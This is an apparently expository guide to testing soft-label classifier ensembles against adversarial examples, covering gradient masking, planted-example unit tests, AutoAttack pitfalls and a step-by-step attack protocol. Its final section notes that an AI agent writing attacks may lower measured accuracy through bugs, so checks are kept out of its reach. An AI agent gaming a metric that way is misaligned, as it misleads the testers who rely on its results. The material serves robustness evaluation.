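*Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) presents zero gradients as a partial defence. Its method takes a weighted average of soft predictions from different kinds of classifier, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The "soft" in the title refers to this combination, not to the training labels. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers divide the input space into cells and, in the paper's theorem, give the same output everywhere within a cell, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The paper calls them immune.

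By the theorem, the ensemble's answer stays correct if the altered image stays in the same cell for every immune member, these members hold more than half the total weight, and they agree on the correct class. The proof begins with the zero gradients but doesn't need them. No attack, with or without gradients, can change a member's output while the image stays in its cell. A zero gradient offers no protection once the image leaves the cell, because the attacker can find the change in another way.

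The theorem's requirement that the image stay in its cell is also hard to meet. In a forest of 100 trees that each compare ten input values with thresholds before reaching an answer, a change that crosses any of those 1,000 thresholds moves the image to a different cell. If each threshold independently has a 1% chance of being within the attacker's reach, the chance that the attacker can't move the image out of its cell is only about 0.004%. Leaving the cell doesn't necessarily change the forest's decision, but the theorem no longer applies.

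The last step of the proof fails when the immune members give soft predictions, as forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers usually do. Suppose there are two classes and the immune members hold 60% of the weight. If they give the correct class a probability of 0.6, they contribute 0.36 to that class's average. An attacker who completely fools the other members then gives the wrong class an average of 0.64. For the proof to work, the immune members' weight multiplied by their probability for the correct class must exceed one half, so with 60% of the weight they would need a probability above 0.83.

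Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that transferred and gradient-free attacks remain possible. The only evidence their summary table lists for the theorem is that three of eight members are immune. The table doesn't give the members' combined weight or the result of any attack. Nearest-neighbour classifiers were the original example of gradient masking, so a tester who gets zero gradients from them should switch to another attack.

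### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far look for symptoms of gradient masking. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack directly, by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar unit test on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

The test suits networks whose last layer is linear. Let $h(x)$ be the features that enter this layer. In a simple version, the tester picks a random point $x^*$ at the edge of the allowed region and replaces the last layer with one that has only two classes, "original" and "planted". The new layer chooses "planted" when the score

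$$s(x')=w\cdot\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)-\tau\|w\|^2,\qquad w=h(x^*)-h(x),$$

is positive, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. At the original image the score is $-\tau\|w\|^2$, so the answer is right. At $x^*$ it is $(1-\tau)\|w\|^2$, so the answer is wrong. As long as the two points have different features, the modified network has an adversarial example within the limit. All the earlier layers stay the same, along with any masking they cause. The attack doesn't know $x^*$ and has to find an error by its usual means.

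If the planted region is large, random guessing will find it. The tester can make the task harder by raising $\tau$ or by requiring the new layer to classify many other random points as "original". A linear layer with 512 features can split up to 513 points into any two groups, as long as their feature vectors are affinely independent. The tester should also run a random search on the modified network, since an attack that does no better than random search is getting no benefit from the gradient.

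Every member of the ensemble must get a new last layer built from the same $x^*$. All the members are then wrong at that point, so the ensemble is wrong whether it averages, votes or picks a member at random. If each member had its own planted point, there might be no image that fools the ensemble.

The tester must also scale the new scores to the size of the member's original logits. If a distilled student normally has a logit gap of 500 but its new layer produces a gap of 5, the attack would pass the test because the new layer had removed the cause of the masking.

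The test would have exposed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences that later attacks broke. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes it as a necessary condition, because an attack that fails the test will most likely overestimate robustness. An attack that passes may still miss the real adversarial examples. Classifiers without a linear last layer, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, need a modified version of the test.

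### What AutoAttack catches

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, three adversarially trained models and one model known to mask its gradients. The table shows the total share of images fooled after each attack, with one of the trained models as an example.

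| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained model | Masked model | Passes per image, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 64.3% | 196 |
| Adding targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| Adding FAB | 32.2% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| Adding Square Attack | 32.2% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the adversarially trained model, the last two attacks used more than three-quarters of the computation and succeeded on no further images. The other two trained models gave almost the same result. On the masked model, Square Attack succeeded on almost half of the images that had survived the three gradient attacks. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two Auto-PGD attacks are enough for models without masking. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether a new ensemble masks its gradients, so leaving out Square Attack to save time would remove the attack most likely to reveal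 masking.

AutoAttack can also fail against a soft-label ensemble because of a simple set-up mistake. It is designed to take logits, but an ensemble that averages probabilities has no logits of its own. If the tester supplies the probabilities instead, the rescaled margin loss stops working properly. For example, if a model has logits of 10, 5 and 0, raising the second logit to 6 lowers the ratio in that loss from 0.5 to 0.4 when it is computed from logits, but only from 0.993 to 0.982 when it is computed from probabilities. The tester should supply $\log\bar p$, the logarithm of the averaged probabilities, because applying a softmax to it gives back $\bar p$ exactly. This doesn't restore a member's gradient if that member's own softmax has flattened it.

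The AutoAttack software prints warnings for several of these problems, including outputs that change between identical runs, outputs that already look like probabilities, zero gradients, and images on which only Square Attack fools the model. Each warning means that the standard score may be too high and that the tester should change the attack.

An AutoAttack run without warnings is still only a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack also uses only the ensemble's combined output, so unlike MORA it can't identify which members would be easiest to fool.

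### A protocol for one ensemble

Take five CIFAR-10 networks that learned from teachers at five different temperatures. Each adds fresh noise to the image, and the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. The attacker has the weights, may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and gets one try per image. The tester could proceed in this order:

1. Attack a control ensemble of the same design, with hard labels and no noise. The attack should leave almost no accuracy. If it leaves more, repair the attack first.
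2. Fix the noise to a single draw and attack each member separately, after rescaling its logits. Run the unit test on the members and then on the ensemble.
3. Attack the sum of the members' logits. Divide each member's logits by their typical gap, so that the student trained at the highest temperature doesn't dominate.
4. Attack the averaged probabilities by raising $\log\bar p_j-\log\bar p_y$ for each wrong class $j$.
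5. Attack the vote itself. Use the gradient of an average to choose each step, and the real vote to judge the result. Add a greedy attack on the members that are still right, and a gradient-free attack that sees only the chosen class.
6. Reweight the members as MORA does, so that the attack concentrates on those that are still right and easiest to fool. Three of the five are enough.
7. Turn the noise back on and average the gradient over several draws at each step. Double the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.
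8. Transfer images from simpler copies: the same networks without noise or voting, a second ensemble trained by the same recipe, and the hard-label control.
9. Save the most damaging version of each image and check it with a separate script.

The attacks in steps 2 to 7 should start with large steps and shrink them, use several random starts, and target each of the nine wrong classes. With 100 attack steps, five starts and 20 noise draws, step 7 alone takes 90,000 passes through the ensemble per image, or 450,000 through its members. So it makes sense to run the attacks that need less compute first and remove every image that reliably fools the real ensemble.

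Step 5 uses what Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real model forwards, but computes the gradient with a substitute for the part that has no useful slope. On two defences they studied, using the substitute in both directions was far less effective or failed altogether. Against CrossMax, however, attack images computed entirely on a copy with a plain mean worked well. Neither approach is always better, so the protocol includes both.

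In step 7, the attacker must average gradients during the search rather than average the finished adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence called Mixup Inference, which blends the input with random other images and averages the resulting soft predictions. Its designers' adaptive attack averaged the adversarial examples from several ordinary attacks, but this worked no better than the ordinary attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random blends at every iteration, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57% to 43.9%. The underlying adversarially trained network had 42.5%, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

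The script in step 9 should share no code with the attack. It loads the original and altered images, rounds the altered pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and confirms that none differs from the original by more than 8. It then runs the deployed ensemble on the result. The pixel check would have caught the error in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where the code measured the limit from the wrong starting point. Because the ensemble adds noise, the script should run each image many times with new draws. If the tester chose an image because it did well on certain draws, the tester can't also use those draws to measure its success.

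### What to report and when to stop

The main result should count each image under the attack that worked best on it. If $A_i(a)$ is the share of noise draws on which the ensemble classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, the robust accuracy over $n$ images is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a A_i(a)\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i(a).$$

Many papers report accuracy under the single best attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the ensemble classifies it correctly under every attack. This accuracy can be much lower when different attacks fool different images.

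A reader also needs the accuracy on clean images, the accuracy left after each step of the protocol, and the results for the control ensemble. A plot of accuracy against the size of the change to the image should extend to the point where the attack always succeeds. The number of images should be reported too, because it affects the margin of error. With accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points for 1,000 images and about nine for 128. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the code and the exact weights they tested. For an ensemble, the release should include every member, the combination rule, and the saved adversarial images.

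To find out whether soft labels help, the tester should repeat the whole protocol on an ensemble trained with hard labels, keeping the noise and voting method the same. If the two ensembles score the same, the soft labels have added no robustness, even if the scores differed widely under plain PGD.

The tester can stop early if accuracy falls below that of a comparable adversarially trained network, since the ensemble then offers no advantage in robustness. Tramèr and colleagues likewise did not try to drive every defence to 0%. If accuracy stays higher, the tester should continue until more steps, starts and noise draws no longer lower it, the attack passes the unit test, and new kinds of attack fool no further images.

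To check whether the remaining accuracy is likely to be real, the tester can also remove the noise from the ensemble above and attack the average instead of the vote. If this stripped ensemble ends at the same accuracy as the full one, the noise and vote are probably not hiding adversarial examples. The members themselves could still be masking their gradients, so the measured accuracy remains an upper bound on robustness. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar comparison on ME-Net, a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Their attack reduced ME-Net to 15% accuracy at 8/255, and removing the deletion and reconstruction step did not make the attack any stronger, which suggested that the underlying network had some robustness of its own.

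### Attacks written by AI agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that people must design them by hand for each defence. Their argument still applies to fixed attacks such as AutoAttack, which treats every model the same way, but not to an AI agent that reads a defence's paper and code, forms a hypothesis about its weak point, and writes a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the tools needed to break all 13 defences they studied already existed. The hard part was choosing and combining them, and an agent can try many combinations.

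Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from 2018 as attacking them, so an agent that did only the rebuilding would have saved about five-sixths of that work. Running the attacks still takes computing time, but a shortage of expert labour is becoming a poor reason to test an ensemble only with transferred images.

The separate script matters more when the attack is automated, because an agent told to lower a defence's accuracy can do so through a bug, such as exceeding the permitted change or testing the ensemble in training mode. The script and the deployed model should therefore be stored where the agent cannot edit them. An image that passes the script is a valid adversarial example no matter who or what produced it. If the agent finds none, the tester should be as sceptical as if a person had failed, and should ask whether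 the agent's attack could pass the unit test.
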